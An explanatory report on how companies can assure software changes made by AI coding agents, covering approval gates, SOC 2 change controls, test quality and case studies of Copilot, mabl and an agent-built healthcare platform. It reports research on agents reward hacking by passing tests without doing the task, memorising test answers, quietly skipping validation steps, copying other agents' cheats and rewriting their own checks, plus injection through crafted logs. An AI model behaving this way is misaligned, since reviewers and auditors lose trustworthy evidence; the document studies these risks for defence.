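# Assurance for AI coding agents that move from drafting tests to changing production software

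## How a software change reaches production, and what an agent alters

An AI coding agent is a language model that carries out multi-step software work by calling tools, such as a shell for running commands, an editor, and an interface to a company's code repository. Earlier coding assistants produced snippets for a person to copy and paste. Agents now write whole changes and run the tests, and in some companies they also merge the result and release it to customers. Assurance means giving other people grounds to trust such a change. It consists of a claim, such as that the change is fit to release, and evidence that a sceptical outsider could check. Before agents arrived, software companies had established ways of doing this that relied on people to write each change, read it and take responsibility for it.

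Published figures on how much code AI writes are high, but they measure different things. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged to production as of May, counting only lines it could attribute to Claude. Anthropic calls the figure conservative because its attribution has gaps and the remaining lines include auto-generated files that no human typed. An AI laboratory using its own product is probably near the top of the range. The developer-analytics firm DX asked developers at many companies how much of their merged code AI had written without major human rewrites, and got 27.4% for the first quarter of 2026. DX's next quarterly report gives 52.7%, but it also gives 34% for the first quarter, so a change of method or sample may account for part of the rise.

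### One change, from ticket to production

This invented example follows the outline of one in *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software-delivery company JFrog. A wholesaler takes orders through an endpoint, an address on its servers where customers' programs send requests. One customer's faulty script has been submitting the same order hundreds of times a minute, slowing the service for everyone else. An engineer files a ticket in the company's work-tracking system, asking for a limit on how often any one customer can call the endpoint.

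A developer gives the ticket to a coding agent. This starts a session, one run of the agent from its first instruction to its end. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, permissions and logs. It gives the agent access to the ticket and to a copy of the repository, which holds the company's code and the history of every change to it.

The agent reads the ticket, finds the function that handles orders and adds a token bucket, a common rate limiter. Each customer gets a bucket that holds at most *B* tokens and refills at *r* tokens a second. Every order uses one token, and the server refuses orders when the bucket is empty. A customer can therefore place at most *B* + *rt* orders in any *t* seconds. The ticket contains no numbers, so the agent sets *B* to 20 and *r* to 5, which allows up to 70 orders in ten seconds.

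The tests come next. They are small programs that run the new code and compare the result with the right answer. One sends 21 orders at once and checks that the server refuses the last. Another empties the bucket, waits a second and checks that five more orders go through. The agent saves all this as a commit, which records one exact state of the code, called a revision. The version-control software computes the revision's identifier, the commit hash, from its contents and history, so changing a single character produces a different hash.

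The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into main, the branch from which the company releases its software. A branch is a line of development within the repository. The agent also posts a summary on the ticket and marks the ticket as awaiting review.

Opening the pull request starts the CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous deployment) pipeline, which automatically builds and tests code and releases it to running systems. The pipeline runs the company's whole test suite, including the tests the agent has just added. This run is a required check, meaning it must pass before the repository allows a merge. An account other than the one that opened the pull request must also approve the change. Repository settings that enforce such requirements on named branches are called branch protection. Together, the two requirements form a gate, a point that a change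 cannot pass without specified evidence.

A colleague reads the diff, which lists line by line what the change adds and removes, and approves the change. The developer merges it, and the pipeline copies the new version to production, the servers that take real orders. The agent then closes the ticket.

The change has a flaw. The wholesaler runs four servers behind one address, and the agent's code keeps each bucket in the memory of whichever server received the order. A customer whose orders are spread evenly across all four servers can place 280 in ten seconds. The tests passed because they ran against a single server.

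### Four stages of authority

In this story, people still approve and merge the changes. Companies differ in how much of the path they hand over to agents, so it helps to separate four stages: drafting tests, editing production code, merging, and deploying.

When an agent only drafts tests, those tests cannot change the software customers run, but they can mislead the company about how that software behaves. If a person had written the flawed rate limit and the agent only the tests, the tests would still have passed, giving the team a false reason to stop looking for the flaw. A test can also record what the code does rather than what it should do, and then fail when somebody fixes the bug. In both cases, the harm occurs when a person relies on the test results. The potential harm grows each time the agent is given more authority, because a required check can catch only the faults its tests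 detect.

Once the agent edits production code, its mistakes can end up in the product. It can now build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests, which will then agree with each other, as they did over the four servers. Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*, also warn that attackers could steer an agent with crafted log messages or error outputs, and that reviewers may trust its output more than they should. An attacker could do the same through a customer's email quoted in a ticket. A careful reviewer can still stop a bad change at this stage.

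Merging removes that last condition. Every other developer can then end up building on code that no person has examined, so a defect can spread into unrelated work. A subtler failure occurs when a colleague approves one revision and the agent merges a later one. Branch protection can cancel an approval when new commits arrive, but only if someone has turned that setting on for the branch.

When an agent has authority to deploy, the time between a mistake and its effect on customers shrinks to minutes. A rate limit set too low turns away paying customers. A faulty database change can delete records, and restoring the old code does not bring them back. A team may also grant this authority without noticing. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes Bashi AI, a London fintech startup where any push to the branch named "production" deploys automatically. In such a setup, an agent that can merge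 into that branch can also deploy.

The four stages leave out control-plane authority, which may be the most dangerous kind. Barnes and colleagues use the term for authority to change the pipeline's configuration, deployment policies and approval gates. They distinguish it from data-plane authority, which covers local interventions such as writing a patch or rerunning a test. The two are easy to mix up in practice because many teams keep the pipeline's configuration in the same repository as the code. An agent with permission to edit the code may therefore be able to rewrite the checks its own work must pass.

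Barnes and colleagues found that none of the research prototypes and industrial platforms they examined gave agents control-plane authority without human approval. They relied partly on vendors' documentation, which they concede may be incomplete or coloured by marketing, and which is a poor guide to what a hurried team permits. They worry more that agents' permissions will expand gradually. An agent allowed to write patches might later get permission to edit workflow definitions, then deployment thresholds. Each extension looks reasonable on its own, but together they can shift control over releases from human reviewers to agents.

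### Separation of duties and criterion CC8.1

The main traditional defence against a bad change is separation of duties, the rule that the person who makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. Accountants apply the same rule to payments. The rule guards against fraud and against mistakes that people miss in their own work. The wholesaler enforces it in software in a typical way, by requiring approval from a second account.

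Business customers often ask for proof that a supplier follows rules of this sort, commonly a SOC 2 report. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant assesses a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A type 1 report covers the design of the controls. A type 2 report adds the accountant's opinion on whether the controls worked over a stated period, with a description of the tests and their results.

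CC8.1 is the criterion for software changes in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). To meet it, a company must authorise, document, test and approve the changes it makes to software, data, infrastructure and procedures. The accompanying "points of focus" add that authorisation comes before development starts, that testing and approval come before the change goes in, and that emergencies have a separate process. These points are guidance, and AICPA states that using the criteria does not require assessing each one.

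The wording of CC8.1 does not require two-person review. Manji makes the same observation and describes approval from a non-author as the evidence Bashi AI chose to offer.

The guidance has since moved closer to such a rule. Colby's *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (2023) explains that AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 but not the criteria themselves. According to *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, a guide from the audit firm Wolf & Company, the revision stresses segregation of duties, so that no one can approve or test their own work. A company can still meet CC8.1 by other means, but it should expect questions about segregation of duties. A company that names non-author approval as its control has to show that the control works. The wording on testing is awkward for the wholesaler, whose agent wrote both the rate limit and the new tests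 for it.

### What an approval was supposed to mean

On GitHub, where many companies keep their repositories, an approval records an account, a revision, a state and a time. Separation-of-duties controls treat that record as evidence that a second person examined the change. Manji points out that this "assumes that an account stands for a person". The assumption was reasonable when only people operated accounts, but an agent can work through a developer's own login. If the wholesaler's reviewing colleague had also delegated the job, and a second agent had read the diff and submitted the approval through the colleague's account, the repository would hold the same entry as if the colleague had done the review.

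The volume of agent work makes such delegation tempting. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's report that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. Many of these proposed changes may never have been merged, but someone has to look at each one. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck inside the company.

The old controls also relied on the person who made a change being available afterwards. Kainan and Hershman describe them as built for someone "who stayed with the change", whom a reviewer could ask what they did and why. Once an agent's session ends, there is no one to ask. If an auditor wants to know half a year later why the wholesaler's limit is 20 orders and not 200, the developer can only say that the number came from the agent. A new session would give a plausible explanation without remembering the decision.

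JFrog sells tools for controlling software delivery, so it has an interest in this argument. A fair reply is that people forget and change jobs, and that a full transcript of a session is better than anyone's recollection. That holds only if the transcript survives and someone can find it from the commit. Manji says that Claude Code, the Anthropic agent used at Bashi AI, deletes its transcripts after about 30 days. A type 2 examination commonly covers several months.

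### Four questions for assurance

If an account name no longer settles who did what, the evidence for a change has to answer four questions directly.

A change's provenance is the record of who or what produced it, from which instructions and with which tools. For the rate limit, this includes the text of the ticket as it stood when the agent read it, the model and the harness, and the session in which the numbers 20 and 5 first appeared. The commit may include none of this except the developer's name, so Kainan and Hershman propose a signed record of the missing information.

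The diff covers only the repository, but the agent also read and wrote in the ticket system and started the pipeline. If it had looked up real customers' order rates in a live database before choosing its limit, the diff would look the same. Each of these systems keeps its own log, perhaps under a different account name, so someone has to combine the logs to trace which systems the work involved.

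A boundary crossing is an action that passes from one area of authority to another, such as from a test environment to production. The merge into main and the deployment were both crossings that the wholesaler intended. The evidence should identify each crossing, the permission that allowed it, and the person who granted that permission. Clicking "allow" when the agent asks to run a deployment script is an action approval, which permits a single command. The developer who clicks may not have read any of the code that the script releases.

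The company has to account for exceptions, which are changes that depart from the normal process, with or without authorisation. Suppose the faulty script brings the order service down at two in the morning, and the engineer on call switches off the approval rule so that the agent can merge its fix at once. CC8.1 allows for this through its emergency process, and Manji expects an auditor to judge a late approval under a recorded emergency procedure differently from no approval at all. The evidence would have to show who declared the emergency, which protections were off and for how long, and who reviewed the fix the next day. Without those facts, the repository would show only a merge with no prior approval, just as it would if the agent had switched off the rule by itself.

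## When tests and monitors mislead: a healthcare platform built by agents

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes how an operator with no formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, covering scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. A developer at the wholesaler could have spotted the rate limiter's flaw by reading the code, but this operator could not realistically check code that way. She could not have written the software herself, so she relied on tests, monitors and reviewing agents to judge whether it worked, and several of them misled her.

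Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator in June and August 2026. Where possible, they checked her account against six months of project records, including decision logs, incident records and audit reports. The study covers only one case, and the operator's account may be too favourable because she had created both the platform and the process for checking it. The failures she reported are therefore more informative than the successes.

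### How a change reached production

The main coding agent began each session by reading the project's rulebook, its current task and issue lists, and files of reusable procedures. These files carried lessons from one session to the next. The operator described the feature she wanted, the agent proposed an approach, and she approved or revised it before the agent wrote any code.

The change then had to pass the project's tests. A second agent reviewed it in a fresh session, without seeing the conversation that produced it. After that, the change went to staging, a private copy of the system where the operator could try the new page or workflow herself. It reached production only after she explicitly approved it. The agents could use the repositories, the test data and the staging system, but file permissions and the system's architecture prevented them from accessing production data.

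The operator also had new agents that had not taken part in development run wider audits. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question, and each answered without seeing the others' replies. After a confirmed failure, the agent fixed the fault, searched for similar ones and, where appropriate, added a test. Agents could propose new lessons at the end of a session, but she decided which ones to keep, which was sensible because a bad lesson would affect every later session.

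The separate reviewer was not fully independent, because the builder, the reviewer and the wider audits all used Anthropic's Claude models. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that all three may have shared blind spots.

Staging worked well for anything the operator could see on a screen. The clearest failures involved things she could not see, such as whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished.

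### Four misleading signals

Several backup monitors checked that intermediate steps in the backup process had happened, but none established that a usable backup existed. People could naturally take the monitors' success messages to mean that the practice could recover its data after a breakdown. However, a backup job can start and finish on time and still leave a file that nobody can restore. The direct test is to restore the backup on another machine and look at the records.

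An audit stopped running without raising an error. The operator saw no reported problems, just as she would have if the audit had run and found none. To tell the two cases apart, she needed a dated record of every run and an alarm when an expected record did not arrive.

Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. Suppose a project has 50 checks, ten crash before reporting, and 38 of the other 40 pass. The report shows 95%, although only 76% of the checks are known to have passed. If one of the two failing checks then crashes too, the reported rate rises to 97%. Dividing by the number of checks in a fixed list of expected checks removes the error. The fintech startup Bashi AI had a related problem: its merge script misread failed checks.

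The most serious incident began when a monitor classified legitimate work as a failure only because it had run for a long time. The monitor repeatedly attempted an automated repair, which disrupted the platform's operations. In the other three cases, a person could still have investigated before acting. A monitor that can intervene needs much better evidence of a fault than one that can only raise an alarm, because a false alarm does little harm by itself.

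### What 69 out of 84 means

Ferris and Bonilla also compared the project's checks with four outside security standards that nobody had consulted when creating the checks. These were the OWASP Foundation's lists of common security risks for web applications and for programming interfaces, MITRE's list of 25 dangerous software weaknesses, and the HIPAA Security Rule, which sets US safeguards for electronic health information. The existing checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82.1%.

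For a project run by someone without formal training, that is a good result. But it only counts the topics for which a check existed. For example, a monitor that never established whether a backup was usable could still count towards coverage of a backup requirement. The standards are also public, so the models may have learned them in training. Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that the platform was secure, and they did not assess whether it complied with HIPAA.

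### Test oracles and seeded faults

"I don't trust a test just because it passes," the operator told Ferris and Bonilla. She arranged for targeted failures to be recreated to confirm that the corresponding checks failed.

Her distrust reflects what software researchers call the test-oracle problem. A test needs an input and a way to decide whether the output is correct, called the oracle. Inputs are easy to generate by the thousand, but an oracle requires knowledge of what the software should do. If the test's author takes that knowledge from the code, the test will repeat the code's mistakes.

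Mutation testing is a systematic version of the operator's habit. A tool makes many small edits to working code, each producing a faulty version called a mutant, and runs the test suite against each mutant. The suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails, hangs or crashes. The mutation score is the fraction of valid mutants that the suite kills.

The wholesaler's rate limiter, with its 20-token bucket and refill of five tokens a second, gives a small example. Here is how its two tests, the burst of 21 orders and the five orders after a one-second wait, fare against eight seeded faults:

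| Seeded fault | Effect on customers | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket holds 21 tokens | One extra order in a burst | Yes |
| Refill of 4 tokens a second | Tighter limit than intended | Yes |
| Refill subtracts tokens | Customers soon locked out | Yes |
| Orders use no tokens | No limit at all | Yes |
| Refill of 6 tokens a second | 80 orders in ten seconds, not 70 | No |
| Order needs more than one token in the bucket | Bursts stop at 19 orders, not 20 | No |
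| No cap on saved tokens | Over 144,000 orders at once after eight idle hours | No |
| One bucket shared by all customers | One busy customer blocks the rest | No |

Both tests pass on the original code and together run every line of the limiter, so its line coverage is 100%, but its mutation score is only 0.5. More tests could catch the other four faults. For example, checking that the server refuses a sixth order after the one-second wait would expose the faster refill.

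Even a perfect score would leave the original flaw in place, because the tests run on one server and the wholesaler has four. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an evaluation gap, where tests fail to enforce the stated requirements under the conditions they assume, from a model gap, where those assumed conditions differ from the real ones. Mutation testing can reveal an evaluation gap, but the missing servers are a model gap, which a check on the running system after deployment would have a better chance of finding.

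Mutation testing also requires a suite that passes on the current code. If that code already contains a bug, a test that exposes it fails and has to be left out of the analysis. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) studied 101,123 model-written tests for Java code with known bugs. It found that coverage and mutation scores helped to compare models when the code was correct, but when the code might already be wrong, coverage was unreliable and mutation scores did not apply.

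### Tests written after faulty code

Faulty code also makes models worse at writing tests. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 11 models descriptions of programming problems and either correct or incorrect code. The models' tests were right, meaning that a correct solution passed them, 73.9% of the time with correct code and 47.1% of the time with incorrect code. In one set of problems, about 98% of the wrong tests GPT-4 wrote when given incorrect code had a fault in the expected answer (the oracle), not the input.

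On 41 tasks from real projects, the models' tests detected 13.5% of bugs when the models were given correct code and 7.1% when they were given the buggy version. The selection was favourable, because the researchers had tried 993 tasks and kept those for which the models produced any correct tests. The models were also much weaker than today's.

A newer experiment comes closer to how agents work. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write solutions to programming tasks and kept faulty ones that were fairly hard to detect. Each model then wrote tests, either in a conversation that contained its faulty code or in a new one with only the task description. A test detected a fault if it failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution. The models detected about 14% of the faults when the conversation included the faulty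 code and 25% when it did not.

Line coverage was between 95% and 99% in both conditions, so it cannot explain the difference. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference. The models were mostly small and the tasks were short, so the exact rates may not apply to the best current agents. Still, the result suggests an easy precaution, which is to have a fresh session write the tests from the ticket before it sees the code. It would not have helped the wholesaler, because the ticket did not mention the four servers.

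Other evidence is much more favorable to agents. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and asked three coding agents to replace them. The average mutation scores were 0.82 for Claude Code, 0.78 for Cursor and 0.72 for Codex, compared with 0.63 for the human-written tests. Much of the agents' lead came from writing more tests, and it narrowed on larger projects, where Codex scored about the same as the human-written tests.

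The researchers also replaced function bodies with code that did nothing and counted the tests that still passed. Such tests made up 8% to 14% of the agents' suites and 11% of the human ones, so empty tests are not unique to agents. The researchers then looked more closely at 675 Codex runs. In 11.1% of them, the agent kept a faulty oracle, sometimes preserving behaviour that it had recognised as wrong. Pasternak and colleagues recommend treating agent-written suites as drafts that need review.

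These results are compatible because the tasks differed. The 240 projects already had passing test suites, so the agents' tests mostly recorded the behaviour of working code, whereas Konstantinou's models had to detect that the code was wrong. Agent-written tests therefore seem to protect well against later breakage but to be weak evidence that a new change is correct, which is what its reviewer needs to establish.

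Agents' tests may also overlap heavily with developers' tests. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), researchers seeded 1,962 faults into code that agents had patched. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of the faults, but existing tests in the same files or the developers' held-out tests also caught most of these. Only 5.2% of all the faults were caught by the agents' tests alone. A team without the held-out tests would gain more from the agents' tests than the 5.2% figure suggests.

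*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese et al., 2026) found that agent-supported pull requests added more tests than human-authored ones but changed and deleted fewer existing tests. The comparison did not settle whether agents affect test quality, but it suggests that a team may have to ask explicitly for existing tests to be maintained.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

So far the agents' tests have been wrong by mistake. An agent can also try to pass the tests while neglecting the task they are meant to check, which researchers call reward hacking. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this by changing the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told agents to put the instructions first, so any pass counted as cheating.

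On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when the researchers had changed one expected test result, and in 54% when they had added a contradictory test. On short programming puzzles with one changed result, it cheated in only 2.9%. These are 2025 models, and the rates depended heavily on the set-up. On puzzles with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On project tasks with a contradictory test, letting the agent stop and flag the problem for a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

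Restricting access to the tests also reduced cheating. Hiding them nearly eliminated it but made agents worse at the original tasks, which could be done without cheating. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that decline, although agents could still write code that handled the tested cases differently from others.

Zhong and colleagues also tried using language models to detect the cheating. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the project tasks. A team that relies on a reviewing agent, as the healthcare operator partly did, should not treat the lack of a warning as proof that the coding agent didn't cheat.

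*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger programs, with 30 tasks ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature separately. Held-out tests then checked whether the same features worked together, without adding new requirements. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely.

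The most extreme result was a "compiler", a program meant to translate code into a form that a machine can run. It had stored the answers to the visible tests, so it passed 97% of them but none of the held-out tests. Earlier in the same run, the agent had produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure chose the fake because it selected programs by their visible test results.

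Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but failed in combination. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The researchers count the whole gap between the two scores as reward hacking. That stretches the term, because much of the gap looks like ordinary incomplete engineering. The distinction hardly matters to someone deciding whether to release the software, because the visible results are equally misleading in both cases.

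Well-protected tests can withstand agents' attempts to cheat. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, agents tried at least once to game the grading on 15 of the 20 tasks the researchers audited, but none of the attempts earned credit.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Most of these experiments tested agents working alone, but teams increasingly run several at once, and agents read one another's work in shared repositories. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether one agent's cheating affects the others. The tasks came from *ImpossibleBench*, and each had one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions required agents to report such a problem and never work around it.

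Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, in which each submission was automatically labeled accepted or rejected. In the first round 33% cheated, even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced the rise to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. A project rulebook could easily contain a similar sentence.

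Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The acceptance label was part of the reason. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut the rate from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat was accepted. With a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one.

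A reviewing agent gave only partial protection. It approved only one of the 172 cheating submissions it read, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those submissions cheated. Although nearly all of the submissions were labeled as rejected, their code still showed the agents a way to pass.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cautions against ranking companies on this basis, because Hu and colleagues had found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Cheating also carried over less when a new session continued the work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

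Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates do not measure how often this happens in companies. The experiments do show that cheating can keep spreading even when a reviewer catches nearly every cheat. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes studying whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop the spread. Deletion would destroy evidence that a company may need to account for its changes, so the company could instead keep rejected work in an archive that people can read but coding agents cannot.

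## From ticket to pull request across repositories: GitHub Copilot and mabl

The healthcare operator described every feature to her agent herself. In a larger company, the request usually arrives as a ticket that people from several departments may have edited, and the work can spread over many repositories. GitHub sells Copilot cloud agent, which runs in a temporary environment on GitHub's service and can change only one repository at a time. The software-testing company mabl built a system for its own 25 engineers, in which agents take a ticket through planning and coding across more than 75 repositories.

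### Copilot's limits on a single task

A developer can start Copilot by assigning it an issue, GitHub's version of a ticket, or by mentioning it in a pull request comment. According to GitHub's *Risks and mitigations for GitHub Copilot cloud agent*, only people with write access to the repository can do this, and the agent never receives comments from anyone else. On a public repository, where strangers can comment, this blocks the easiest way for them to give the agent instructions.

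According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, each run can change only one repository, works on one branch at a time and stops after 59 minutes. Each task produces exactly one pull request. The agent normally gets a new branch whose name begins with "copilot/", and its credentials let it push commits only to that branch. This is a stronger safeguard than an instruction to stay on one branch, which a confused agent could ignore.

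The agent also has its own identity. Each commit lists Copilot as the author and the developer who requested the work as co-author. If an agent used the developer's login instead, only the developer's name would appear. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced in April that every commit now carries a signature, which shows that the commit came from the agent and hasn't been altered since. The signature doesn't show that the code is correct, so Copilot could sign a commit containing the wholesaler's rate limiter with its four-server flaw.

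Each commit message links to the log of the session that produced it, so a reviewer can trace a line of code to the agent's work on it. The log may not last as long as the link. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examines 121 documents covering four coding agents, the platform controls on their work and the providers' terms. It distinguishes records that last as long as the repository from logs with a stated expiry and records tied to a single session. The link is part of the repository's history, but a company should save its own copy of the log.

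Copilot cannot mark its own pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* adds that if a repository requires approvals, the requester's own does not count. This preserves separation of duties by treating the requester as one of the change's makers. If the repository does not require approvals, the rule does not stop the requester from merging the agent's work without anyone else's approval. An administrator can also let GitHub's separate reviewing agent submit approvals that count, so the second approver need not be a person, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

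Some branch rules, such as one that accepts commits only from named authors, are incompatible with Copilot. GitHub blocks the agent until an administrator changes the rule or exempts Copilot by listing it as a "bypass actor". A company that chooses the exemption should record it as a standing exception, with the name of the person who granted it.

### Work with no single requester

Excluding the requester is simple when one developer assigns one issue. *Shared agentic work with GitHub Copilot in Microsoft Teams* (GitHub, 2026) describes sessions in which anyone in a chat can add context and steer the agent, but only participants with write access can have it make changes. In the Slack version, GitHub (2026) attributes the pull request to the Copilot app rather than to any one participant.

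If five of the wholesaler's developers shape a change in such a chat and one of them approves it, the approver has helped make the change, but the pull request carries only Copilot's name. GitHub lets administrators require an additional approval for these pull requests, so a repository that normally needs two would need three. The additional approver could also have taken part in the chat. GitHub's announcements mention no rule excluding participants, but silence in a vendor's documentation is weak evidence that no such rule exists. When Farrag and Saber had other readers retest eight of their own claims that something was missing, the readers refuted five.

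Copilot can also start work without a person prompting it each time. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* describes standing instructions that run on a schedule or when an event occurs, such as a new issue. Anyone with write access to a private or internal repository can create an automation. GitHub attributes the work to the automation's creator, who cannot approve the resulting pull requests.

Administrators cannot see other people's automations, but they can see the sessions those automations start, including the prompts. GitHub stores automations outside the repository, so a developer can change an automation's prompt without a pull request, and Git keeps no history of the old wording. To show where an automated change came from, a company therefore has to keep the prompt from the session that made it, because the automation's current prompt may be different.

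### mabl's labels and plans

mabl describes its own system in a two-part article, *How We Built a System for AI Agents to Ship Real Code Across 75+ Repos*. The company keeps its tickets in Jira, Atlassian's work-tracking product, and its agents run mainly on Claude Code.

An agent first analyses the ticket, searches the relevant repositories and their history, and posts a summary on the ticket with its open questions, estimated difficulty and confidence. Next, an agent writes a plan that names the files and endpoints to change, the test cases, and the steps for validating the result. An agent starts writing code only after the plan is written. It then runs tests and opens pull requests, each linked to the ticket and the plan.

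Labels on the ticket, such as "planning-needed" and "implementation-needed", record progress and determine which phase can run next. mabl states that an agent cannot reach implementation without completing planning. In interactive mode, the process pauses between phases for a person's comments. In headless mode, it continues by itself if the analysis has no open questions, cites specific files and has a contained scope. If the agent finds warning signs, such as a breaking change or a large scope, it adds the label "claude-blocked" and waits for a person.

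Planning first would have helped the wholesaler, because a plan reading "20 orders, refilling at five a second, counted in each server's memory" would have let the engineer object before any code existed. mabl credits planning with cutting implementation failures by about 60%, but it does not publish the counts or define a failure.

The labels may be a weaker barrier than mabl suggests, because its Jira connection also lets agents change them, and the article mentions no separate check on who changed one. An agent that sets the next label too early might not stop where it should. In a similar GitHub feature, agents propose changes to an issue's labels or status for a person to accept. GitHub (2026) calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to edit the issue can skip the proposal. A company could make the labels a firm barrier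 by denying the agent's account permission to set "implementation-needed".

The confidence gate has a related weakness because it relies on the agent to count its own open questions. If the agent chose the limits of 20 and five without noticing that the ticket lacked them, it would report no open questions and proceed.

mabl relies on firmer controls at the end. Every merge needs one human approval, and an AI reviewer can block a pull request but cannot approve one. Another agent repairs trivial failures such as unused imports. It stops if the last two commits were both its own fixes, and it will not retry a fix that the pull request's author has reversed. After approval, the full test suite runs before the merge.

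None of this guarantees that an agent carried out its validation plan. mabl reports that when Claude has trouble launching the application, it often quietly skips large parts of the plan. The automatic pre-push checks mabl lists would not reveal this, because they cover formatting, code style, types and compilation. Besides the plan on the ticket, a reviewer needs a record of which steps ran and which were skipped.

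### What mabl's figures show

mabl counted 291 pull requests in October 2025 and 732 in March 2026, with a steady 25 or so contributors. It gives the increase as 291%, which does not follow from the counts. They show a rise of about 152%, and a rise of 291% would have required some 1,138 pull requests in March. Since the stated percentage equals the October count, a copying slip seems likely. The conclusion of the same article puts the increase in "PR velocity" at 77%.

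The figures for AI's share of commits also vary. One passage gives 17% in October 2025 and 70% in March 2026. In another, the share triples from 5% to 15% around January, and in the conclusion it rises from 10% to 39% in six months. These figures may cover different repositories or periods, but the article does not reconcile them. The raw pull-request counts are the easiest to interpret, though they come from a company that sells testing tools to teams adopting agents.

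The pull request counts suggest that human approval remained feasible at mabl. March's total works out to 33 pull requests per working day, or about 1.3 per engineer if they shared the reviewing equally. However, the counts don't measure how carefully anyone read the pull requests. The closest available figure for quality is mabl's estimate that the agent misunderstands how another program's interface works in about 5% of pull requests. At March's volume, that could mean up to 37 such pull requests a month, which mabl expects its reviewers to catch.

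### Jira's agent loops

Atlassian is building a version of this process into Jira. In a post published ahead of a September 2026 event, it described agent loops that continuously scan for well-defined, unassigned tickets. The loops hand each ticket to Atlassian's coding agent, which writes and tests a change, then opens a pull request for people to review. In a companion feature, another agent checks every pull request against the company's coding standards. Both features were in private early access when the post was published.

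When an engineer assigns a ticket to an agent, the assignment is some evidence that a person wanted the work done and chose to start it. Agent loops remove this small decision. A loop scans for tickets and starts work on them itself, so anyone who writes a clear enough ticket may in effect have commissioned code. The guidance for CC8.1 calls for authorisation before development begins. A company using loops would therefore have to decide whose tickets count as authorised, and enforce that before the scan picks them up.

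### An inventory of systems

Much of an agent's work never appears in the diff. mabl's agents can query and update tickets, search the company wiki, trigger tests, manage test environments and operate a desktop application. They connect to these systems through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for giving models access to outside tools, which Copilot also uses. By default, Copilot can read only the repository where it is working, but a repository's MCP settings can widen that access.

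An inventory for one change should list every system the agent read, every system it wrote to, and the credential it used for each. Suppose the wholesaler's customers complain that refused orders simply disappear, and an engineer files a ticket asking for automatic retries. The work involves a client library, which customers' programs use to send orders, and a gateway, which passes those orders to the four servers. The inventory might look like this:

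| System | Read | Written | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jira | Ticket, comments, a pasted customer email | Plan, status label | Agent's Jira account |
| Client-library repository | Code and history | One branch, one pull request | Token limited to that branch |
| Gateway repository | Code and history | One branch, one pull request | Token limited to that branch |
| Order-service repository | Rate-limiter code | Nothing | Read-only token |
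| CI/CD pipeline | Test results | Two test runs | Token issued for each run |
| Live order database | Yesterday's refused orders | Nothing | A developer's own login |

The last row deserves the most attention because the agent only read from the database, but the developer's login could probably have changed or deleted orders. The inventory should therefore also note what each credential allowed. "Nothing written" follows from the permission if the token was read-only, but somebody has to confirm it from the database's own log if the agent used the developer's login.

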